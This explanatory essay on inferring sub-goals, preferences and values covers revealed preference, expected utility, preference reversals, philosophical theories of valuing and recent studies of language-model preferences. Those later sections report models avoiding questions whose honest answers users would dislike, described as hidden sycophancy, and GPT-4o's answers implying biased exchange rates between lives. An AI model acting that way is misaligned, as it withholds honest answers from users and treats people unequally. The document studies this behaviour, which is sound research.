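These scores are for the sub-goals people named, which were less closely linked to the routes they took. When a journey had several equally short routes, the route participants had taken passed through the sub-goal they later named 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 70.5 per cent if they had picked among the shortest routes at random. The gap is small, though too large to be chance. One reason it is small may be that participants named their sub-goals several minutes after making the journeys, when they knew the network better. The instructions had also suggested that sub-goals might help, so the experiment is better evidence about which sub-goals people choose than about how often they use them.

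### Telling a sub-goal from a final goal

While the simulated mouse is carrying out "go to the doorway", it makes the same moves as a mouse that only wants to reach the doorway. Watching it then go to the cheese helps only a little in telling whether the doorway was a sub-goal, because a mouse with two final goals might also pursue one after the other.

A better test is to make the doorway useless by putting the cheese in the left room, where the mouse can see it, and starting again. This leaves the food as attractive as before, whereas outcome devaluation makes it less attractive. If the mouse now goes straight to the cheese, the doorway was a sub-goal.

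If the mouse still goes to the doorway, it may want to be there for its own sake, but there are other explanations:

- It may not have noticed the cheese. The experimenter can let it eat some in the new place before the test.
- It may have already committed itself to the doorway. An agent that always finishes its sub-goals, or pays a high deliberation cost, will carry on this time but not on the next attempt.
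- It may be acting out of habit. If so, it should have trouble when something blocks its usual path, whereas a mouse that wants to reach the doorway will look for a way round.
- The doorway may have another use, such as a quick escape. The experimenter then has to remove that use as well.

The last possibility is hardest to exclude for goals that help with almost everything, such as having money. Someone who keeps earning after she has paid for everything she planned to buy may love money, or may be worried about emergencies. A person can also want something partly for its own sake and partly as a means to something else. The father who wants his child to do well partly so that he himself can sleep would still help the child if he slept soundly anyway, though perhaps less.

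Often an observer can't change the situation and has only a record of what someone did. The goals the observer infers from it then depend on how they think the person plans. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who crosses a city by taxi when borrowing a friend's bicycle would have been faster. She may have chosen between taking a taxi and walking, which had both always worked before, without thinking of the bicycle. An observer who assumes that she considered every option may instead conclude that she likes sitting in taxis.

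To see how large the mistake can be, suppose the journey takes 10 minutes by bicycle, 20 by taxi and 60 on foot, and she follows the noisily rational rule with each minute counting as −1 and $\beta$ at 0.1. If she considers all three and has no special liking for taxis, she takes one 27 per cent of the time. If she likes taxis enough to make up for the 20 minutes, she takes one 73 per cent of the time. Five taxi rides out of five would then favour a liking for taxis by about 150 to 1. But if she never thinks of the bicycle, she takes a taxi 98.2 per cent of the time without the liking and 99.8 per cent with it, so the same five rides favour a liking by only 1.08 to 1. The rides alone can't show which observer is right, but reminding her about the bicycle and seeing what she then chooses might.

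Cundy and Filan's method applies the noisily rational rule to options as well as single actions. The observer sees a path but not the options behind it, so the method considers every way of dividing the path into options and adds up their probabilities:

$$P(\text{path} \mid R) = \sum_i P(\text{path} \mid o_i)\, P(o_i \mid R),$$

where $R$ is a possible reward function and each $o_i$ is a sequence of options that could have produced the path. They tested it on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares, who sometimes took a detour through a familiar square near the destination. Standard inference had to explain the detour by what the driver liked about the squares along the way. With the right options included, the method recovered the driver's preferences much more accurately.

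The method also did better at predicting the targets of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The improvement remained when Cundy and Filan had only a rough idea of which options the players had. However, the number of ways to divide a path can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the method is hard to use outside small environments.

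All these tests assume that a sub-goal stays a sub-goal. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that means can become ends, which he called the *functional autonomy* of motives. One of his examples was a former sailor who may first have gone to sea to earn a living, but now has another income and still longs to go back. Allport was opposing the idea that all adult motives continue to serve the basic drives they grew from.

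Sceptics can reply that the sea has only acquired a new use. The sailor may now want it for the company or the feeling of being good at something, and would be just as happy to find these on land. We could test this by offering them on land, but nobody can list everything a person might get from the sea. Repeated failures to find another use therefore make Allport's explanation more likely but don't prove it.

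Something similar could happen in an artificial agent. An option keeps its internal reward when the task changes, which is partly why agents can reuse options. The agent's higher-level policy determines whether it still goes to the doorway. If that policy keeps choosing the doorway after the cheese has moved, the agent will behave as if the doorway had become an end in itself, although further training on the new task may correct this.

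Allport later distinguished motives that persist mainly through repetition from those that become part of how people see themselves. Suppose the woman who took up running has reached the weight she wanted and then finds her usual path closed. If she ran only out of habit, she may well stop. If she drives across town to another route, she probably wants to run.

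## Preferences and what choices show about them

Suppose the woman who took up running has a free hour and could run, swim or stay at home. If she runs, she has apparently ranked running above the other two, at least for that hour. A preference is a comparison between options, so the obvious evidence for a preference is a choice between those options. Economists have worked out how much a series of choices can show about what someone prefers. Psychologists have found that people's apparent preferences can depend on how someone asks about them, and AI researchers have run into the same problem with language models.

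### From choices to a ranking

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers through what they buy, without assuming anything about their feelings. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a different one instead, she reveals a preference for the one she bought. Her purchases are consistent if she never reveals the opposite preference on another day.

A shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears when apples cost £1 and pears £2. A week later apples cost £2 and pears £1, and she spends £10 on four apples and two pears. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost her only £8. She has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no single ranking fits both purchases if she would rather have more fruit than less. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a record of purchases fits some utility function as long as it contains no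 contradictions of this kind, whether between two baskets or along a longer chain.

Passing this test means little if the shopper could not have failed it. If her budget doubles while prices stay the same, and she spends all of it, her new purchase can't contradict her earlier one because she could not have afforded it before. If she does fail the test, her tastes may have changed during the week, so failing doesn't prove that she is confused.

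### From a ranking to a scale

A ranking of A over B over C doesn't tell us whether B is nearly as good as A or barely better than C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that choices between gambles can settle this, if the chooser's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
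- *Continuity*: if she ranks A over B over C, there is some chance of A, with C otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when each is only one possible result of a gamble and the rest of the gamble is the same.

Someone who satisfies all four chooses as if she were maximising *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

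Let A be a week by the sea, B a week in a city and C a week at home. We can set the utility of A at 1 and of C at 0. We then offer her a choice between the city for certain and a gamble on the sea, with home otherwise, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens at a 70 per cent chance of the sea, then

$$U(B) = 0.7 \times U(A) + 0.3 \times U(C) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

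The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. If we had set home at 10 and the sea at 30, the city would come out at 24, which is still seven tenths of the way from home to the sea. The scale also predicts choices she has not yet made. If a week in the hills is worth 0.4 to her, she should choose it over a coin toss between the city and home, which is worth 0.35. But the 0.7 does not mean she would enjoy the city 70 per cent as much as the sea, because she may just dislike taking risks with her holiday.

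People often violate independence. In an example Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options, so no utility function fits both choices.

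### Recovering beliefs as well

We knew the odds of the holiday gamble because we set them, but in most real choices the observer has to work out how likely the chooser thinks each outcome is. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Frank Ramsey showed how to recover beliefs and utilities together.

1. Find an event that she doesn't care about in itself, such as a coin landing heads. If she prefers the sea to home but doesn't mind which side of the coin wins her the sea, she must think heads and tails equally likely.
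2. Use the coin to measure utilities. If she finds some holiday exactly as good as a coin toss between the sea and home, it is worth 0.5. Further coin tosses between outcomes already measured fill in the rest of the scale.
3. Use the utilities to measure other beliefs. If she finds the city, at 0.7, exactly as good as "the sea if it rains tomorrow, home if it doesn't", she thinks the chance of rain is 70 per cent.

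In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from axioms about preferences among acts, where an act is a list of what would happen in each possible state of the world. His approach, like Ramsey's, requires an outcome to be worth the same whichever state occurs. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry. If £10 is worth the same to them in either case, we would conclude that they think rain is 50 per cent likely. But if £10 is worth twice as much to them in the rain, because they will need a taxi, the same indifference means they think the chance of rain is only one in three.

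Savage's axioms also require her to rank acts that could not exist, such as one that guarantees a sunny picnic even if it rains.

### Is a choice a preference?

Daniel Hausman argues that choices can't define preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs. One of his examples is Romeo, who takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he chooses death when life with her is available, but it would be absurd to conclude that he prefers death to life with her.

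A defender of revealed preference can reply that we should describe the options as Romeo saw them, so that he chose death over life without Juliet. This describes his preference correctly, but only because we already know he believed Juliet was dead. Ramsey's and Savage's methods could in principle infer that belief from his other choices, but they require many choices and must assume that an outcome is worth the same to him whatever else is true. Hausman therefore seems right that a choice is evidence of a preference and not the preference itself.

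Amartya Sen pointed out a different difficulty. A polite guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but takes nothing if only one is left. She fails the usual consistency test because she ranks an apple above nothing in one case and below it in the other. We can remove the contradiction by treating "taking the last apple" as a different option from "taking an apple". But if we can always redescribe options this way, no choices will ever count as inconsistent. To use the test, we need some idea of which differences between options matter to the chooser.

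### Preferences that depend on the question

Suppose we know what someone believes and have described her options properly. Utility theory then implies that any sound way of asking about her preferences should give the same ranking. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets like these:

- a safe bet, with a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
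- a long shot, with a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

The safe bet pays $3.95 on average and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Students who chose a safe bet should have asked more for it than for the long shot in the same pair, but 127 of them asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

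Two more experiments varied the method. The table gives the share of choices that the later prices contradicted, worked out from the published proportions.

| Participants and method | After choosing the safe bet | After choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary money | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary money | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

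Carelessness should produce contradictions in both directions about equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the first experiment, students asked on average $3.56 more for the long shots than those bets would pay, but 7 cents less for the safe bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas too (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

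Economists suspected that preference reversals occurred because the students had too little at stake. David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). When they paid some participants according to their decisions, the share of safe choices in which people put a higher price on the riskier bet rose from 56 to 70 per cent. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals persisted in all of Grether and Plott's variations, but that Cox and Grether made them less frequent in 1996, in experiments that examined incentives, repetition, feedback and markets.

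The reversals could mean that people's preferences are circular. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in *The causes of preference reversal* by adding a sum of cash as a third option. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. If she chooses $5 over the long shot, her choices are consistent and her price for the long shot was too high. If she chooses the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safe bet, her choices form a circle. About two thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, and only about a tenth from circular preferences.

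Slovic and others concluded that people often construct preferences when asked for them, rather than just reporting ones they already had. The newest reply is that noise could produce much of the evidence for this view. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the safer of two bets. When choosing, each person picks the bet she prefers 95 per cent of the time. Setting prices is harder, and she puts the higher price on the bet she prefers only 70 per cent of the time. Then 77 per cent of people will choose the safer bet but only 62 per cent will put the higher price on it, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

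In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which pairs of percentages are possible if preferences are stable, and checked 747 past experiments against this. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the results were compatible with stable preferences. For some experiments, they could also compare each person's choices with their own valuations. Under stronger assumptions about noise, this more powerful test rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. However, choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half the groups, and less cautious in the rest.

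Noise alone does not easily explain the results of Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment. Students chose the safe bet 51 per cent of the time but priced it higher only 12 per cent of the time. If they had stable preferences and followed them more often than not, both when choosing and when pricing, they must have preferred the long shot in at least three quarters of cases and still chosen the safe bet in more than a third of those. Yet they rated their preferences as fairly strong, and rated the ones they later reversed just as strong. The way the question was asked probably did affect the answer. But the two bets in each pair were worth nearly the same on average, so the experiment shows that people have no settled ranking of such close options, not that they have no settled preferences at all.

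### Language models that rank outcomes

Researchers can put thousands of choices to a language model at little cost. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then fitted a utility function in which each outcome has an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. The probability that a model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

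$$p_{12} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time.

The larger models' choices fitted such a function better. If the answers were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. The rankings also barely changed when the researchers translated the questions or reworded them for GPT-4o. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

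Some models, however, chose the first option (or the second) regardless of what it was. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. This fits their explanation well, because a model that ignored the options would have kept answering "A".

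In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in different countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. On a four-point scale without a middle, it favoured some countries over others. Forced choices may make a faint leaning look like a strong preference. Alternatively, developers may have trained the model to give a neutral answer whenever it can. We could test the second explanation by putting more lives on one side, because a model that is neutral only because it values all lives equally should then choose the larger number.

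Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, varied the outcomes themselves by writing three better and three worse versions of each of 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They then had models compare all seven versions with 30 other statements. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one, but this held across all seven versions in only 59.5 per cent of cases, averaged over 16 model set-ups. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time, so they could distinguish better versions from worse ones.

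Even one small dip counts as a failure in this test, and most of the curves rose overall. Still, the results cast doubt on the claim that larger models are more coherent. With reasoning off, the middle-sized version of GPT-5.4 passed 54 per cent of the time and the largest 41 per cent. With reasoning on, they passed 74 and 59 per cent of the time.

Models seem to be less consistent about amounts than about rankings. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that paraphrasing a question greatly changed how much models appeared willing to pay for a feature. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a particular person would pay for things, and no single utility function fitted the answers. A claimed exchange rate, such as ten lives for one, therefore needs much more evidence than a claimed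 ranking.

### Language models that do what they choose

GPT-4o never received the car or the money, so its choices were only stated preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten companies choose tasks and carry them out. Each model gave its choice on the first line of its answer and then started the task.

In one experiment, AI models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 items or 40. Three of the tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). A model with only a preference for writing less would choose the shorter version of both kinds, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative tasks that needed equal amounts of text. Models usually chose the shorter version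 more often when the task was tedious. The difference was larger in more capable models, most clearly among those that always reason before answering.

They call this *tedium aversion*, but the models may have been avoiding errors. A longer list of conversions offers more chances to make a mistake, while a metaphor has no single right answer. Giving the models a calculator would help to separate the two explanations.

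In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 avoided questions if the user would probably not welcome an honest answer. Other things being equal, the odds were about 6 to 1 against a model choosing a question that it had itself rated high on this feature. Wang and colleagues regard this as a hidden form of sycophancy, in which the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. They estimated the effect of potential harm separately, so general caution about harmful questions doesn't easily explain the result. The result also doesn't show that the models would lie if they had to answer.

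The third experiment used work tasks from different industries. Models tended to prefer professional and technical work to real estate. The table compares the two sets of choices. The odds show how strongly, on average, models favoured the option in one position, first or second, regardless of what it was. The correlations are between the rankings of a typical pair of models, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning unrelated.

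| | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Position bias in models that reason first | 1.7 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Position bias in models that do not | 3.8 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Agreement about categories or industries | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Agreement about single questions or tasks | 0.63 | 0.46 |

Llama 3.3 70B favoured the work task listed first by 257 to 1. If always picking the same position expresses indifference, this model had almost no preferences among the tasks. Wang and colleagues' scores correct for position, but their count of circular preferences does not. On questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, even after the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. On work tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation between capability and circular preferences so weak that chance could easily explain it. The researchers reply that a model with circular choices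 is incoherent whatever the cause. Its choices are incoherent, but a habit of picking the first option is not evidence of conflicting preferences about the work.

The agreement between models shows that their choices are not random, but it doesn't show where the preferences come from. Models share much of their training data, and Wang and colleagues could not test them before their final training. It is also debatable whether having to do the task makes a choice more sincere. A student who sells a bet for too little loses money she wants, but a model that chooses carelessly loses something only if it already cares which task it does.

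### Do the preferences carry over?

If a model really prefers one thing to another, the preference should show up in more than one kind of test. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, checked this in January 2026 with 24 models. They asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, until they could rank 16 of them. They made a second ranking from what the model said it would do in 3,000 written dilemmas. How well the two rankings matched depended on which answers the researchers allowed:

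| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one | Must pick one | Varied widely (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must pick one | Generally higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. When models could answer neutrally to the questions about values, their weak preferences dropped out, and the strong ones that remained matched their choices in the dilemmas better. When they could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many models gave too few definite answers for a ranking. A correlation of 0.2 or 0.7 is therefore partly a result of the method. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the choices reveal less about preferences than those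 in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted a utility function for each of seven models, and these functions predicted new choices with 94 per cent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other models judged the entries and were not told whether the outcome was ranked high or low.

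Work done for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could do better, since work written after a direct appeal for effort won 77 per cent of the time. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the outcome. We therefore can't assume a model will act on a preference just because it states that preference consistently. The result doesn't prove that the rankings reflect no real preferences, since someone can prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it.

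In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard tests of economic preferences and had them play three games in which players' own interests conflict with the group's. Preferences from the tests did not consistently predict how a model would play, but preferences inferred from one game helped to predict its choices in the others. Watching a model do similar work is therefore probably a better way to find out what it will do as an agent than asking it to rank outcomes.

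A stable pattern of choices is good evidence that a model will choose the same way from similar options in a similar format. It doesn't show why the model makes those choices. A model that avoids unwelcome truths may be trying to spare the user's feelings or to avoid a bad rating. If a user asks for blunt criticism and promises a high rating for it, a model that cares about ratings should give it, while one that wants to spare the user's feelings may still hesitate.

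## Values and how they differ from preferences

Two smokers always take the cigarette when a friend offers them a choice between a cigarette and chewing gum. One is happy with her choices, while the other wishes she didn't want to smoke. Their choices reveal the same preference, but they seem to differ in what they value.

A different choice might distinguish the unhappy smoker from the happy one. Suppose a doctor offers each a free pill that permanently removes the craving for tobacco. The unhappy smoker takes it and the happy one refuses. But someone who sees nothing wrong with smoking might also take the pill, because cravings are a nuisance on long flights. To interpret the choice, we need to know what valuing is, and philosophers disagree about that.

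### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A smoker may have a *first-order desire* to smoke and a *second-order desire* not to have that desire. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and always loses the struggle against it. The other, whom Frankfurt called a *wanton*, doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. Frankfurt thought that all non-human animals and very young children were wantons.

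A person can want to have a desire without valuing its object. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand them, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt therefore gave more weight to *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a certain desire to be the one that moves her to act.

Frankfurt was explaining free will, but David Lewis used a similar idea to define values. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), Lewis wrote that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He defined valuing something as desiring to desire it.

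Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that second-order desires are only more desires. A smoker may want to be free of her craving and also want to remain the kind of rebel who has it. It is unclear why either wish should count as her real view, and a third-order desire would only raise the question again. Frankfurt holds that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one desire. Watson finds this arbitrary if it just means refusing to form desires of a still higher order. If the commitment is what matters, the smoker could commit herself directly to giving up smoking, and the higher-order desires would be unnecessary.

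### Judging something good

Watson holds that to value something is to judge it good. He describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no merit at all in injuring his opponent, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh, but he wants to do it anyway. More often, people see some good in what they want but want it more strongly than they think it deserves.

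Appetites and values can also support each other. Most people value good meals partly because they get hungry, and would feel a loss if a tasteless capsule replaced both food and hunger. They would refuse a pill that removed hunger, whereas a smoker who is unhappy with her craving would accept one that removed it.

Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a calm moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good life. They must also have some influence on what she does. If the smoker were never even slightly inclined to give up, we should doubt that she values giving up. Guilt about doing something isn't enough to show that a person values avoiding it, because her upbringing may have taught her to feel guilty about something she now considers harmless. What she says while tempted may not be enough either, since a strong desire can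 briefly change her judgement. The smoker may sincerely call a cigarette after dinner one of life's great pleasures, and disagree an hour later.

The best objection to this definition is that it is too demanding. Watson admits it is something of a fiction that most people have a coherent plan of life they can articulate. Oxford University Press's *Gary Watson*, a set of study questions, raises the problem of children and people with Alzheimer's disease, who may have trouble judging what makes a life good. A woman with dementia may be unable to explain what makes a life good and still care deeply about her garden. Anyone who thinks she values it needs a less demanding definition. The definition also can't be used to explain what makes something good, which Lewis wanted to do, because it already relies on the idea of goodness.

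### What someone would want if she knew more

Economists and some philosophers have tried to avoid the word "good" by starting from preferences and correcting them. John Harsanyi distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which she shows in her behaviour, from her *true* preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. Richard Brandt asked which of a person's desires would survive if she repeatedly and vividly imagined the relevant facts. A smoker's desire to smoke would fail Brandt's test if it disappeared after she repeatedly and vividly imagined what lung cancer is like.

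Peter Railton refined this approach by asking what a fully informed person would want her actual self to want. A fully informed smoker would have no use for a leaflet about lung cancer, but she would want her uninformed self to read one. Smith (1989), in a paper also called *Dispositional Theories of Value*, groups Railton with theorists who, like Lewis, define value by a favourable attitude under certain conditions and treat that attitude as a kind of desire.

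However, information can change a desire without correcting it. Someone who vividly imagined her friends digesting their food might stop enjoying dinner with them, but this wouldn't show that she had been wrong to value those dinners. A defender can exclude such cases by requiring that the imagining not distort her judgement, but must then say which changes are distortions, which partly depends on what is worth wanting. The account is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe the fully informed smoker. We can give the actual smoker more facts and see whether her wishes change, but a craving that remains after she reads a leaflet might disappear if she knew everything.

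### Measuring values with surveys

Psychologists mostly identify values by asking people what is important to them. The most widely used surveys come from Shalom Schwartz. In one of them, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. Schwartz identified ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). A later version of his theory divides them into 19. He arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

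Some respondents rate every value highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average from their ratings. Someone who averages 5 and rates tradition 5.5 scores 0.5 for tradition, while someone who averages 3 and rates it 5 scores 2. The second person gives tradition a higher priority among their values, despite rating it lower.

Value scores usually correlate weakly to moderately with behaviour. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.1 weak and one of 0.3 moderate. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.3 means that someone in the top half for a value has about a 60 per cent chance of being in the top half for the matching behaviour. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance is 53 per cent.

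Some values are more strongly related to behaviour than others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found strong relations for stimulation and tradition, moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal ones for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. They suggest that social pressure may explain the difference. If social pressure leads nearly everyone to help a neighbour when asked, helping reveals little about who values benevolence. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, 11 of the 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviours meant to express them than with those meant to express any other value.

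*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (2022) found that the relation between a value and behaviour is stronger among people who give the value a high priority than among those who give it a low one. *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?* (2024) found the same pattern one and two years later in samples of 2,333 to 3,135 Australian adults, for both charitable donations and everyday behaviour. But *New Approaches in Exploring Value-Behavior Relations* points out that most studies in this field ask people what they do instead of watching them. People who like to think of themselves as adventurous may exaggerate both how much they value excitement and how often they seek it, which would make the correlation too high.

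Surveys come closest to measuring values in Watson's sense, provided people answer calmly and honestly. They are weaker evidence of values as Lewis or Harsanyi defined them, because they neither ask people which desires they would rather be without nor fully inform them first. A low correlation between answers and behaviour doesn't prove that the answers are false, since people can break standards they really hold, as the unhappy smoker does.

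### Do preferences capture values?

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the assumption behind this and many similar methods, which is that preferences adequately represent human values. Their argument can be put in four premises:

1. A preference ranks one option above another, without giving a reason.
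2. People work out many of their preferences from reasons, which involve concepts such as honesty, beauty or health. These concepts describe a thing as well as evaluating it.
3. An observer who doesn't know someone's reasons is unlikely to predict her preferences among new options in ways she would endorse.
4. Some values can't be measured on a common scale, so people sometimes have no ranking of two options. A utility function ranks every pair.

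A preference theorist can accept the first two premises and reply that a ranking already reflects the reasons behind it. The third premise is harder to answer. Suppose two people choose gum over a cigarette, one to protect her lungs and the other to keep her clothes from smelling. If a shop starts selling odourless cigarettes, only the second has a reason to change her mind, and we could not have worked out from their earlier choices which of them that was.

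The usual reply is to make values part of the utility function, with one weight for health and another for smell. This predicts the difference between the two people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many values are not simple features an observer can identify by looking at an option alone. For example, whether an action is helpful depends on the goals of the person being helped. A preference theorist can answer that a feature may be the result of any calculation, however complicated. That seems right, but it gives up the idea that preferences are basic, because the calculation now explains them.

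For the fourth premise, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a rich one without political freedom. She may think neither is better. If she valued the two equally, a small pay rise in the rich country should decide her choice, but it may well not. A sceptic could say she does have a ranking but isn't sure what it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found real gaps in people's preferences, and suggest replacing the single number for each option with a range or a list of numbers. This premise counts against a single utility function, but not against every way of representing preferences.

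One proposed model divides a decision into three stages. A person evaluates each option by several standards, combines the results into a ranking where she can, and then acts on the ranking. This describes a choice between countries well, but it describes less well a smoker whose craving moves her to act against her own overall judgement. To describe her, a model must also include wants that are not evaluations, as Watson's account does.

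A system that tries to satisfy people's preferences can also change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if success means satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want. An app that made someone crave cigarettes and then sold them to her would satisfy her preferences every time. To explain what is wrong with that, we need to know what she wanted before she used the app, or what she thinks of her craving now.

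### The values that AI models express

Language models seem to learn from text how people use words like "honest". Knowing how to apply the word "honest" is different from valuing honesty, just as an advertiser can know what smokers find glamorous without finding it glamorous.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values in real conversations with Claude, an AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgement more than facts. They counted any normative consideration that appeared to influence an answer as a value, and used Claude to identify these values. For example, if someone complains about her role at work and Claude suggests ways to reshape it, that counts as valuing "personal agency". Human reviewers agreed with 98.8 per cent of the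 labels they checked.

The method found 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent). Many others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value 20.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent when it strongly resisted the user. Huang and colleagues do not settle whether this repetition is appropriate responsiveness or flattery.

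Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful or unethical content. These cases are better evidence of Claude's own priorities, since the user wanted it to act against them. But Huang and colleagues' definition of a value is weaker than any of the philosophical ones. Under it, a polite answer counts as valuing politeness, whether the model judges politeness to be good or only follows its training. They say that their definition concerns patterns in the answers, not the model's intrinsic properties, and that a conversation can't fully determine the values behind it.

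### Making values compete

Other researchers force models to choose between principles. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), models consistently put safety above human autonomy and transparency, and most put privacy and fairness above performance. But when fairness conflicted with privacy, some models gave no clear preference more than half the time.

Conflicts like these also cause trouble for developers who write principles for their models to follow. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that many failures to follow such principles come from trade-offs between them rather than from breaking a single one. For example, a model that withholds a dangerous detail may be putting the rule about harm ahead of the rule about helpfulness.

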